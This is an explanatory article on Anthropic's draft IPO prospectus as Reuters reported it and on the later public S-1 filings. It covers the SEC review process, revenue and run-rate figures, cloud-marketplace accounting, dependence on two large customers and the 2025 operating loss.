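# Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus: revenue, losses and $518 billion in compute commitments

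## How the draft prospectus became public and what followed

Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. US law required it to publish a prospectus first, a document that sets out a company's accounts, contracts, plans and risks for potential investors. Anthropic had been working on a confidential draft since June. On 28 and 29 September, about four weeks before the company published its own version, the news agency Reuters reported much of the draft's contents. According to the draft, Anthropic's sales had multiplied within a year, its losses were larger than its sales, and it had promised to pay its suppliers of computing power more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic has since published newer figures, some much larger.

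Researchers who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over governance and AI safety. It is one of the few companies that develop the most capable general AI models. It mainly sells the use of its model Claude, charged by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. Token use brought in most of the revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and subscriptions a smaller part, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). One of its most popular products is Claude Code, an assistant for writing software. On its website for the share sale, Anthropic said that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible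 development of advanced AI.

### What an S-1 is

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public registers them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the markets. It does this on Form S-1, most of which is the prospectus. SEC staff send comments on the form, and the company revises it until the staff have no more questions. They check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, and leave investors to decide whether the shares are worth buying. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the accuracy of the prospectus. It also carries a notice that the information is incomplete and may change, and that nobody may buy the shares until the SEC declares the registration "effective".

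The early rounds of comment and revision can take place in private. "Emerging growth companies", a legal category for smaller firms, have their own confidential route. Anthropic left the box for that category empty on its form, so it fell under a separate SEC policy that opens private review to larger companies. Private review lets a company learn what the SEC will object to, and still abandon the sale, without showing its accounts to competitors and customers. The SEC said it widened the policy in March 2025 to "facilitate capital formation, without diminishing investor protection", according to Deloitte's *SEC Expands Accommodations Related to Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2025).

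The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* protects investors by setting a deadline for publication. A company that wants private review must confirm in a cover letter that it will publish its registration statement at least 15 days before the road show, the round of meetings in which managers and bankers pitch the shares to investors. It must also publish its earlier private drafts by then. The law firm Fried Frank (2025) noted that the March 2025 changes did not alter this rule. Anthropic would therefore have to publish its draft only if the sale went ahead. The leak made extracts chosen by journalists public about four weeks early.

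Besides the accounts, an S-1 has a long section of "risk factors", which describe things that could go wrong and cost shareholders money. For instance, Anthropic warned in its draft that many of its largest clients had no long-term contracts and could reduce or stop their spending. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes a less familiar risk from the version that Anthropic later published. It is unclear when the actions of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, could legally bind the organisation that uses it, and human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with such agents. Lawyers tend to write risk factors broadly, because shareholders who lose money have a weaker complaint if the company disclosed the danger. A risk factor is therefore not a forecast, and headlines saying that a company "admits" a danger in its prospectus usually overstate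 it.

### Operating loss, net loss and non-cash charges

Anthropic reported two losses for 2025 in the draft, one about five times the other. An invented bakery shows how both can be correct.

The bakery sells $100,000 of bread in a year and spends $180,000 on flour, wages and rent. Its operating loss, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, is $80,000. The bakery had earlier borrowed $50,000 from an investor on a convertible note, which is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. This note converts into a quarter of the company. During the year, other investors decide that the bakery could grow into a chain and value it at $1.4 million, so a quarter of it is worth $350,000. If the bakery records the note at its estimated current value, it must report the $300,000 increase as a loss. This is a non-cash charge, meaning it worsens the reported result but no money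 leaves the business. The net loss, which counts every item, is $380,000.

### What Reuters reported, and what was already known

Anthropic (2026) announced in a brief notice on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The company had not yet set a price or a number of shares, and the submission gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. In August Bloomberg reported that a public filing could come as soon as the end of that month. None came, and by late September Reuters expected the shares to start trading only after the US midterm elections in November. The delay meant that detailed accounts existed for longer without the public being able to read them.

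The first Reuters report appeared on 28 September, when Wang (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, described the company's finances and its expectations for AI. The second, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, followed on 29 September and dealt with the contracts for computing power. Five figures from the draft are the main ones:

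- revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025
- an operating loss of $8.06 billion for the same year
- a net loss of nearly $42 billion, including a non-cash charge of roughly $34 billion
- nearly a quarter of revenue from two customers
- at least $518 billion in commitments for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that AI models need for training and use

The last of these reports, published on 28 September, mistakenly said that Anthropic planned to spend the $518 billion "in coming year". The next day Reuters gave the period as a decade and described a contract with Amazon that runs until April 2036. The earlier wording had already spread. *The Korea Times*, for example, repeated the one-year version in a list of key facts above Reuters' text. Claims that Anthropic would spend half a trillion dollars in a single year probably come from the 28 September report.

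It is not publicly known how Reuters obtained the document. The agency wrote only that it had seen the prospectus, and Anthropic declined to comment on the first report. The word "leaked" comes from other coverage, such as *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026).

The two largest of the five figures had been reported weeks before Reuters published them. On 21 August, Bloomberg's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026) put the 2025 net loss at almost $42 billion, up from about $8.3 billion in 2024, based on documents its reporters had seen. In early September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave a total for the compute deals that was only $1 billion below the one in the draft.

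Reuters noted that the 2025 revenue and operating loss had not been reported before. These figures are smaller but more useful for understanding the business, since they show what customers paid Anthropic in a year and how far that fell short of its running costs. Reuters also explained that roughly $34 billion of the $42 billion net loss was a non-cash charge, reflecting a change in the estimated value of financing. Bloomberg's August article had given the total without mentioning such a charge, so readers could easily have assumed that Anthropic had spent the full $42 billion.

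The remaining details came from the same two reports. Anthropic held $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025. It told investors that about 80% of the compute commitments either could not be canceled or had to be paid whether or not it used the capacity. That percentage matters when reading The Information's total, because commitments are a much lighter burden if a company can cancel them.

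Reuters soon used the document again for an exclusive, which KSL carried as *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The chipmaker's loan is unrelated to Anthropic's net loss of the same size.

### From the October reports to the listing

Anthropic met prospective investors on 14 October and told them that third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters. More of the draft became public six days later. Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion in first half* (2026) put the net loss for the first half of 2026 at $80.7 billion, compared with $13 billion a year earlier. Of that $80.7 billion, $72 billion was again an accounting charge on notes that could turn into shares. Anthropic had submitted its first draft on 1 June, before the half ended, so these results must come from a later revision. IANS's *AI company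 Anthropic records over $80 billion net loss in first half* (2026) credited the same figure to the *Wall Street Journal*.

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October, ending the confidential stage, but the filing still lacked a price and a number of shares. In it, Franzen found the same first-half net loss of $80.7 billion that the October reports had given, beside revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion in the same period a year before. The match is good evidence that those reports rested on a genuine draft, and it lends some support to the September ones too. The compute figure, however, had already changed. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a total almost $50 billion higher than the one Reuters had reported four weeks earlier.

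Anthropic then amended the S-1 three times in a little over three weeks. The first amendment, on 2 November, added results for the third quarter, and it is the source of the most recent figures:

| | Draft prospectus, as Reuters reported it | First amended S-1, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | nearly $4.6 billion (all of 2025) | $33.2 billion (January to September 2026) |
| Net loss | nearly $42 billion (all of 2025) | $104 billion (January to September 2026) |
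| Accounting charge within the net loss | roughly $34 billion | $94 billion |
| Compute commitments | at least $518 billion | $895.4 billion |

The figures in the right-hand column come from the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), which also reported that $70 billion of the commitments fall due within twelve months. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, slightly more than investors had heard in October, and a net loss of $23.3 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also returned to an operating loss.

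The table's revenue and loss figures cover 2025, a finished year, so newer results add to them without replacing them. The compute commitments are a running total that grows whenever Anthropic signs another contract, so $518 billion is now only the total at the time the company wrote the draft.

Anthropic filed the second amendment on 10 November and began its road show the same day, 15 days after the public filing and the earliest the SEC's rule allowed. It offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept the same price range and number of shares and reported that Nasdaq had approved the listing. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic set the final price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million. Trading began on 19 November, 52 days after the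 first Reuters report.

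## Revenue: from $400 million to $4.6 billion

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese account of the public S-1. The 2025 figure matches the "nearly $4.6 billion" that Reuters found in the draft. Revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, about seven times the total for 2025.

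Anthropic has grown so fast that two correct figures for its sales at the end of 2025 can differ by a factor of two, depending on which months they cover. Some press reports have confused them.

### What customers pay for

Businesses mostly pay Anthropic usage fees, billed by the token, for the requests their software sends to Claude, either directly or through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Other customers pay a fixed monthly subscription, such as the Pro and Max plans for individuals. Usage fees brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, or 83% of revenue, Huxiu reported. The remaining $0.8 billion or so came mainly from subscriptions. The split was similar in the first half of 2026, when usage fees made up about $13.1 billion of $16.3 billion in revenue, or 80%.

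Software companies have traditionally charged by the "seat", a fixed monthly price for each employee who uses the software. If a customer has a hundred programmers and pays $30 for each, the seller receives $3,000 a month no matter how much they use it. Under usage billing, the amount depends on how many tokens the programmers use. Handing a whole job to Claude Code uses far more tokens than asking Claude an occasional question, because the model reads many files, writes changes, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again.

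*Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) cites figures from the public S-1 showing that Claude Enterprise users who do not use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users, who do, spend about $1,500. An employee who starts using Claude Code as heavily as that top 5% brings Anthropic about twenty times as much revenue without a new contract.

Revenue can shrink in the same way. A company that sells annual subscriptions usually keeps a dissatisfied customer's money until the contract ends, but Anthropic can lose usage fees within days if a customer switches to a competitor's model or decides its staff are using too many tokens. The draft's warning about large clients without long-term contracts therefore deserves more attention than most risk factors.

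Improvements to Claude can also reduce what a customer pays. According to Huxiu, Anthropic claims that customers can complete a task with Claude Opus 5.5 for about 40% less than with its predecessor, Opus 5. A customer would then have to give Claude about two thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. So far, total usage has grown much faster than that.

### Recognised revenue and run rate

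The $4.585 billion for 2025 is recognised revenue, which a company records as it delivers what it has sold. If a customer pays $240 in December for a year's subscription, the company recognises $20 that month and the other $220 over the following eleven months. With usage billing, it recognises the fee as the customer uses the tokens. Recognised revenue follows standard accounting rules and covers a period that has ended.

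A run rate takes a short recent period and scales it up to a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, described the formula in Anthropic's filing:

run rate = (usage fees over the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription fees × 12)

The run rate multiplies 28 days of usage by 13 to cover 364 days, almost a full year. An extra $100 million of usage in those 28 days therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if the customers never repeat it. Anthropic cautions in the filing that the measure is not a forecast, does not replace recognised revenue and has not been independently checked. Holidays can distort it, and it can include fees from customers who Anthropic later finds have broken its usage policies.

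Run rate and annual revenue are about the same for a company with steady sales, but Anthropic's were far apart at the end of 2025. The two are easily confused. In June 2026, Quartz compared the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic had disclosed in May with "$10 billion in annual revenue" for the year before. Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 was less than half of that $10 billion.

The $10 billion was probably a run rate too. Anthropic's revenue was about $2.04 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, or $8.2 billion annualized, and $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $18.9 billion annualized. If growth was steady, the run rate passed $10 billion in December. Anthropic could therefore have ended 2025 with a $10 billion run rate even though its revenue for the whole year was only $4.6 billion. If so, the run rate rose from $10 billion to $47 billion in about five months.

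The $47 billion figure is consistent with the accounts. A quarter of it is $11.75 billion, and Anthropic recognised $11.56 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. These should be close if growth was steady, because May is the middle month of that quarter and its sales would be near the quarter's monthly average. But Anthropic had not recognised $47 billion in revenue in any year up to then. In the twelve months to the end of June 2026, it recognised about $19.7 billion.

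The May figure now looks too low as a guide to the year that followed. Anthropic recognised $28.5 billion in revenue in the second and third quarters alone. A run rate assumes that sales stay level, so it is too low when they keep rising.

Anthropic's most recent run rate is about $81 billion, as of 31 October 2026. The company left this number blank in its first amendment and filled it in on 10 November. Ehsan multiplied third-quarter revenue by four and got $67.8 billion, which is lower mainly because that quarter ended a month earlier.

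### Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Many companies already buy their computing from one of the three and can add Claude to the same bill. The cloud company keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

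Suppose that a customer buys $100 of Claude usage in this way and the cloud company keeps $20, a fee invented for the example. Anthropic could record the sale in one of two ways:

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's fee, recorded as an expense | $20 | none |
| What remains for Anthropic | $80 | $80 |

Anthropic has the same amount of money in both columns, but gross reporting gives it 25% more revenue and makes the business look less profitable per dollar of sales. If Anthropic spends $50 running the model for this customer, it has $30 left, which is 30% of gross revenue and 37.5% of net revenue.

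*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found in the public S-1 that Anthropic reports these sales gross and records the fees as an expense. OpenAI reports certain cloud sales net, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Both companies may be right, because under US accounting rules the choice between gross and net depends mainly on who controls the service before the customer receives it, which can vary by contract.

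Comparing the two companies' revenue therefore tends to overstate Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI's. If marketplaces charged the hypothetical 20% fee and handled half of all sales, net reporting would cut Anthropic's revenue by about 10%, or $3.3 billion of the $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. An exact correction would require the real fees and the share of OpenAI's sales that it reports net. Until those are known, a 10% lead for either company means little, though accounting differences could hardly explain a 100% lead.

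### Growth by quarter

Anthropic's quarterly revenue shows changes that the annual totals do not. When the company first published its S-1, it had not finished its accounts for the third quarter of 2026 and said only that revenue was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors multiplied that earlier quarter's $197 million by 86 to get about $16.9 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported the exact figure from the first amendment to the S-1, $16.956 billion. Some of the earlier quarterly figures in the table were calculated by subtraction from half-year and full-year totals.

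| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $197 million | | |
| Q1 2025 | $376 million | 91% | $179 million |
| Q2 2025 | $787 million | 109% | $411 million |
| Q3 2025 | $1,382 million | 76% | $595 million |
| Q4 2025 | $2,040 million | 48% | $658 million |
| Q1 2026 | $4,731 million | 132% | $2,691 million |
| Q2 2026 | $11,555 million | 144% | $6,824 million |
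| Q3 2026 | $16,956 million | 47% | $5,401 million |

Revenue growth had been slowing for two quarters when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and cut its prices. Growth then jumped from 48% to 132%. Armstrong sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases use so much that total spending rises. But the price cut may explain only part of the jump, because Opus 4.5 was also a better model than the one before.

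More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models it had released within the previous six months. Azhar (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that new models seem to be what sets off growth. Armstrong compares the company to a film studio, which is only as good as its next film, and describes a leading model as an asset with a "six-month half-life".

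The comparison with a film studio goes somewhat too far. A studio has to sell every new film from scratch, but when Anthropic releases a better Claude, many customers move to it from the old one. The old model's share of revenue then falls sharply even if no customers leave. The 80% figure shows that customers switch models quickly. It doesn't show whether they would switch to a competitor as quickly if Anthropic fell behind, though usage billing would make that easy.

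### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Few companies grow 47% in three months, but Anthropic had grown at nearly the same rate at the end of 2025. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that the third quarter of 2026 was the first on record in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before. The $5.4 billion it added was still more than its revenue for all of 2025.

Anthropic has published numbers for two possible causes, one of which is price. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan reported from the first amendment. Without that reduction, and with the same usage, growth would have been about 52%. But usage might have been lower at the old prices, so the true effect was probably smaller.

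The other cause is that Anthropic turned away some customers. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies. Most were AI developers "distilling" Claude, which means training their own models on its answers, and Anthropic cut them off in August and September, according to Armstrong. If these customers had paid 7% of second-quarter revenue and nothing in the third quarter, revenue from everyone else would have grown by about 58%. That assumption exaggerates the effect of the cut-off, which came partway through the third quarter. Adding back the $600 million as well raises growth to about 63%, still less than half of the second quarter's 144%.

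Most of the slowdown must therefore have other causes, and competition is the most plausible. Armstrong writes that over the summer Anthropic's model Claude Fable faced serious competition from OpenAI and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, that Fable had problems over the retention of customers' data, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. These are two commentators' impressions rather than measurements, but they fit what is known about the business, since customers who pay by usage and change models within months can respond quickly when a competitor improves.

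Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, but there is little evidence for this. Growth slowed from 109% to 76% in the third quarter of 2025, then slowed further in the autumn, when a summer lull should have ended.

Growth was probably weakest towards the end of the third quarter, when Anthropic was also cutting off the customers who had broken its rules. By Ehsan's calculation, the run rate on 30 September was about $71 billion, only 5% above third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. If sales had grown steadily by 47% over the three months, September's pace would have been about 14% above the quarter's average.

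In October the run rate rose by about 14%, from $71 billion to $81 billion. Three months at that pace would bring growth of about 48%, close to the rate for the third quarter and faster than in its final weeks. This lends some support to Mowshowitz, who expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and to Armstrong's impression that Opus 5.5 had at least partly restored it. But this is only one month of data, and run rate magnifies short bursts of usage. Anthropic warns in the filing that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

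### Existing customers and large customers

Anthropic reported "net revenue retention" of about 900% as of 30 September 2026, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were paying about nine times as much in total as they had paid then. The measure excludes new customers.

According to Armstrong, the highest figure any listed software company had previously reported was 189%, by the data company Snowflake in 2019, and the median is about 110%. He notes that the definitions differ. Anthropic counts only "qualified customers", which excludes Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic's figure also reflects usage billing, while other software companies often charge by the seat. Under seat pricing, a customer usually has to hire more people before it needs to pay much more.

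Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If all customers from a year earlier had increased their spending as much as the qualified customers did, they would have accounted for roughly three quarters of the quarter's sales. This estimate is rough because the retention figure leaves out subscribers, but it suggests that Anthropic grew mainly because existing customers used Claude far more. The high retention figure therefore largely reflects how much usage rose in one exceptional year, and is little help in predicting how long customers will stay.

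Retention is also calculated from customers' total spending, so it can hide large differences between them. If ten customers each paid $1 a year ago, and nine still pay $1 while the tenth now pays $81, retention is 900% even though only one customer spends more.

The growth in large customers is some evidence against such a lopsided pattern. According to Ehsan, the number of customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. That is about a 12.5-fold increase, almost matching revenue growth over the same period, and a handful of buyers could not have produced it. However, a customer can reach $100,000 just by using more tokens, so the count and the retention figure partly measure the same rise in usage.

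Rijo reported that more than 1,900 of the 11,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million, including about 250 that had brought in over $10 million. If all 11,900 had spent only the minimum for their group, they would have paid Anthropic about $5.2 billion in total. Anthropic recognised $35.3 billion over those twelve months. The remaining $30 billion came from subscribers, smaller customers and large customers' spending above the minimum. The customer counts do not show how much of it came from the few largest customers.

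## Dependence on two customers

Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, Wang reported from the draft prospectus. Each accounted for 12%, or about $550 million, according to public S-1 figures cited in McEachran's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Anthropic did not name them.

Investors call this customer concentration. Losing a buyer that large would noticeably reduce revenue, and the buyer can use the threat of leaving to bargain for lower prices. The risk may be greater for Anthropic because the two customers are probably companies that resell Claude alongside competing models.

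### Why Anthropic gave percentages but no names

US accounting rules require a company to disclose how much revenue came from each customer that provides 10% or more of the total, but the company may leave out the customer's name. Businesses under common control, such as a parent company and its subsidiary, count as one customer.

Since 2020, the SEC has not required companies to name their large customers. Before then, a company had to name any customer above 10% of revenue if losing it would seriously harm the business. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the public filing, stated that the requirement still applies. Companies often leave out the names. In its report for the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue to a "Customer B." A week later, Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, which rents computing power from SpaceX, according to Cape Fear Advisors'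 *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

The 10% threshold can also hide dependence on a small number of customers. A company that got 99% of its revenue from ten customers, at 9.9% each, would not have to report any of them under this rule.

### Who the two customers might be

The usual guess is that the two customers are Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant of Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code. Both pay Anthropic for Claude and offer it to their own users. In August 2025 VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion run rate at the time.

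That report may have overstated how certain the evidence was. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), credits the $1.2 billion figure to The Information. The Information had not confirmed who the customers were and wrote only that some investors suspected Cursor and Copilot. VentureBeat's sources may have known more, or VentureBeat may have presented the investors' guess as fact.

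Other evidence makes the guess plausible. Cursor said in 2025 that its premium plan depended on multi-year partnerships with Anthropic and other model developers, and GitHub began offering Claude in Copilot in 2024. Two customers at 12% each would have paid about $1.1 billion over 2025, close to the $1.2 billion annual pace reported in mid-2025. But any two customers of the right size would match these amounts just as well.

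Some later commentary names SpaceX and Microsoft instead, because SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and Microsoft owns GitHub. That reasoning fails for SpaceX in 2025, because it signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere only in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*), and the merger took effect on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Microsoft is a reasonable candidate, since it already owned GitHub in 2025. Under the common-control rule, Claude purchases for Copilot would count together with any that Microsoft made for its other products.

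Amazon or Google could be one of the two customers only if it bought a great deal of Claude for its own use. Cloud marketplaces handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, but QbitAI points out that these were purchases by the cloud companies' customers. If Anthropic had counted Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the buyers of everything sold through their marketplaces, at least one of them would have had a share above 15%, which doesn't fit the two customers' percentages.

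Cursor and Microsoft therefore remain the best guess for 2025, but the public S-1 does not confirm it.

### Customers that offer a choice of models

A bank whose staff use Claude is a final user. To switch models, it has to test the replacement, adapt its software and perhaps retrain people. Cursor and Copilot are closer to resellers, and their users can switch much more easily. Cursor also offers models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's xAI, and Copilot users can choose between Claude, GPT and Gemini, according to QbitAI.

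Anthropic can lose revenue from a reseller without any decision by the reseller, if individual programmers pick another model. The reseller can also make another model the default, which moves many users at once.

Resellers often have a reason to steer users to cheaper models. A reseller that charges a fixed subscription and pays Anthropic by the token keeps more money when its users choose a cheaper model. Cursor has gone further and built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to a profile of Anthropic by the research firm Sacra. Cursor's new owner also develops the Grok models. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by the time of VentureBeat's report.

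Anthropic also competes with its resellers, since Claude Code is aimed at the same programmers as Cursor and Copilot. Resellers might respond by moving their spending to another model provider. Spellbook, a smaller reseller that sells AI software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to Sacra, which cites Forbes.

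Anthropic would not necessarily lose all the revenue if a large reseller left. Programmers who prefer Claude could cancel Cursor and subscribe to Anthropic's own Claude Code. Many businesses also stay with the supplier they know. VentureBeat cited a figure that 66% of businesses upgraded to a newer model from the same provider instead of switching. But that figure is from 2025, and switching takes more work for a typical business than for a reseller that already offers several models.

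### How much revenue is under contract

Anthropic's contracts offer limited protection against such losses. Much of the company's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and customers can reduce usage or leave with little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn found in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend.

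Anthropic had $10.8 billion in "remaining performance obligations" at the end of June 2026 and $13.8 billion at the end of September, according to Sacra. This is revenue that customers have committed to under contract but that Anthropic has not yet recognised.

This is an increase of 28% in three months, but quarterly revenue grew by 47%. At each quarter's pace, the total equalled about 85 days of revenue in June and about 75 in September. Anthropic is signing more long contracts, but its other sales are growing faster. Some of the contracts run for several years, so they cover less of the next few months than these figures suggest.

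### If one customer moved half its usage

One of the two customers accounted for 12% of Anthropic's $4.585 billion in revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. If it had moved half its usage to a competitor at the start of that year, Anthropic's revenue would have been about $275 million, or 6%, lower.

The effect on the operating loss depends on which costs fall along with revenue. Salaries and research spending would stay the same. Anthropic would need less compute to answer requests, but it would save money only if it could hand back the unused capacity or put it to another use. The table assumes that serving this customer costs 50 cents per dollar of revenue, a figure invented for the example.

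| Assumption | 2025 revenue | 2025 operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer stays | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| Half its usage leaves and no costs fall | $4.31 billion | $8.34 billion |
| Half its usage leaves and Anthropic saves the serving costs | $4.31 billion | $8.20 billion |
| Half its usage leaves and Anthropic sells the freed capacity to others at the same price | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |

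Even if no costs fell, losing one customer would have increased Anthropic's 2025 operating loss by only 3.4%, because the company was spending so much more than it earned.

This changed in 2026, when the company came much closer to breaking even. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion. If a customer that accounted for 10% of revenue had moved half its usage elsewhere that quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $850 million in revenue. If its costs had stayed the same, its operating loss would have been $1.4 billion, two and a half times the actual loss.

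That is a pessimistic estimate, because Anthropic was short of capacity at the time. It used $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, according to Sacra, and might have needed less if a large customer had left. Losing a customer would do more damage if Anthropic had spare capacity that it still had to pay for, as it would if demand fell generally.

### Whether concentration has fallen in 2026

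No single customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together provided about 25%, according to both McEachran and Sacra. This partly supports the view that the dependence on two customers in 2025 was temporary.

The published shares imply that the two largest customers together provided between 10% and 20% of revenue. The upper limit is 20% because no customer provided more than 10%. The lower limit is what two of the five would have provided if all five were the same size. The whole range is below the 2025 share of 24%.

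The largest customers bring in more revenue than before, but their share of the total fell because revenue from other customers grew even faster. A share of 10% to 20% is $3.3 billion to $6.6 billion in nine months, compared with $1.1 billion from the top two in all of 2025.

The decline may have begun during 2025. VentureBeat's $1.2 billion was 30% of the $4 billion run rate at the time. If the two customers provided 30% of revenue in the first half of that year, they must have provided about 22% in the second half for the full-year share to be 24%. This assumes that VentureBeat and the S-1 refer to the same two customers.

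Concentration probably fell again during 2026. The five largest customers provided 21% of third-quarter revenue, by Sacra's figures. Their share for the first nine months was 25%, which implies about 29% in the first half. Their spending still rose, from an average of about $2.4 billion a quarter in the first half to $3.6 billion in the third quarter.

The number of businesses spending at an annual rate of more than $1 million also doubled, from 500 in February 2026 to over 1,000 by early April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Sacra reports that the more than 11,900 customers spending over $100,000 provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, in the twelve months to the end of September, an average of about $2.2 million each.

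Anthropic expects to keep getting a significant part of its revenue from a limited number of customers, and some of them may account for a larger share of it in the future, according to a passage from the public S-1 that McEachran quotes.

Having many customers protects Anthropic only if they leave for separate reasons. A much cheaper rival model, or a general effort to cut AI spending, could affect thousands of them at once. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were starting to question their AI bills, and cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% put their cost savings from AI below 10%. Despite any backlash, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter.

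Anthropic's customer concentration was modest compared with that of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips in data centres and listed in 2025. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in the year before its listing and an unnamed customer another 15%, according to Fortune (2025). But Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily, because most of CoreWeave's revenue came from multi-year contracts that required customers to pay whether or not they used the chips.

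## The $8.06 billion operating loss

Anthropic had revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025 and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, which left an operating loss of $8.06 billion. It spent about $2.76 for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI spent about $2.60 that year, with an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Anthropic may have made an $8.06 billion operating loss because it sold Claude for less than it cost to run, in which case more customers would have meant larger losses. Or it may have profited on each sale but spent more than those profits developing its next models.

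### Where the money went

Compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion, about three times as much as in 2024, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), an account of the draft. This was 58% of operating costs and $2.74 billion more than Anthropic's revenue. The remaining operating costs were $5.32 billion.

Dina also reports a 2024 operating loss of $2.98 billion. The table combines these figures with half-year results that Huxiu and Nolan took from the public S-1. The approximate figures come from subtraction.

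| | 2024 | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.39 billion | $1.16 billion | $3.42 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | about $2.4 billion | $2.33 billion | $4.99 billion | $7.33 billion |
| All other operating costs | about $0.9 billion | about $0.9 billion | about $4.4 billion | $5.32 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.98 billion | $2.1 billion | about $6.0 billion | $8.06 billion |

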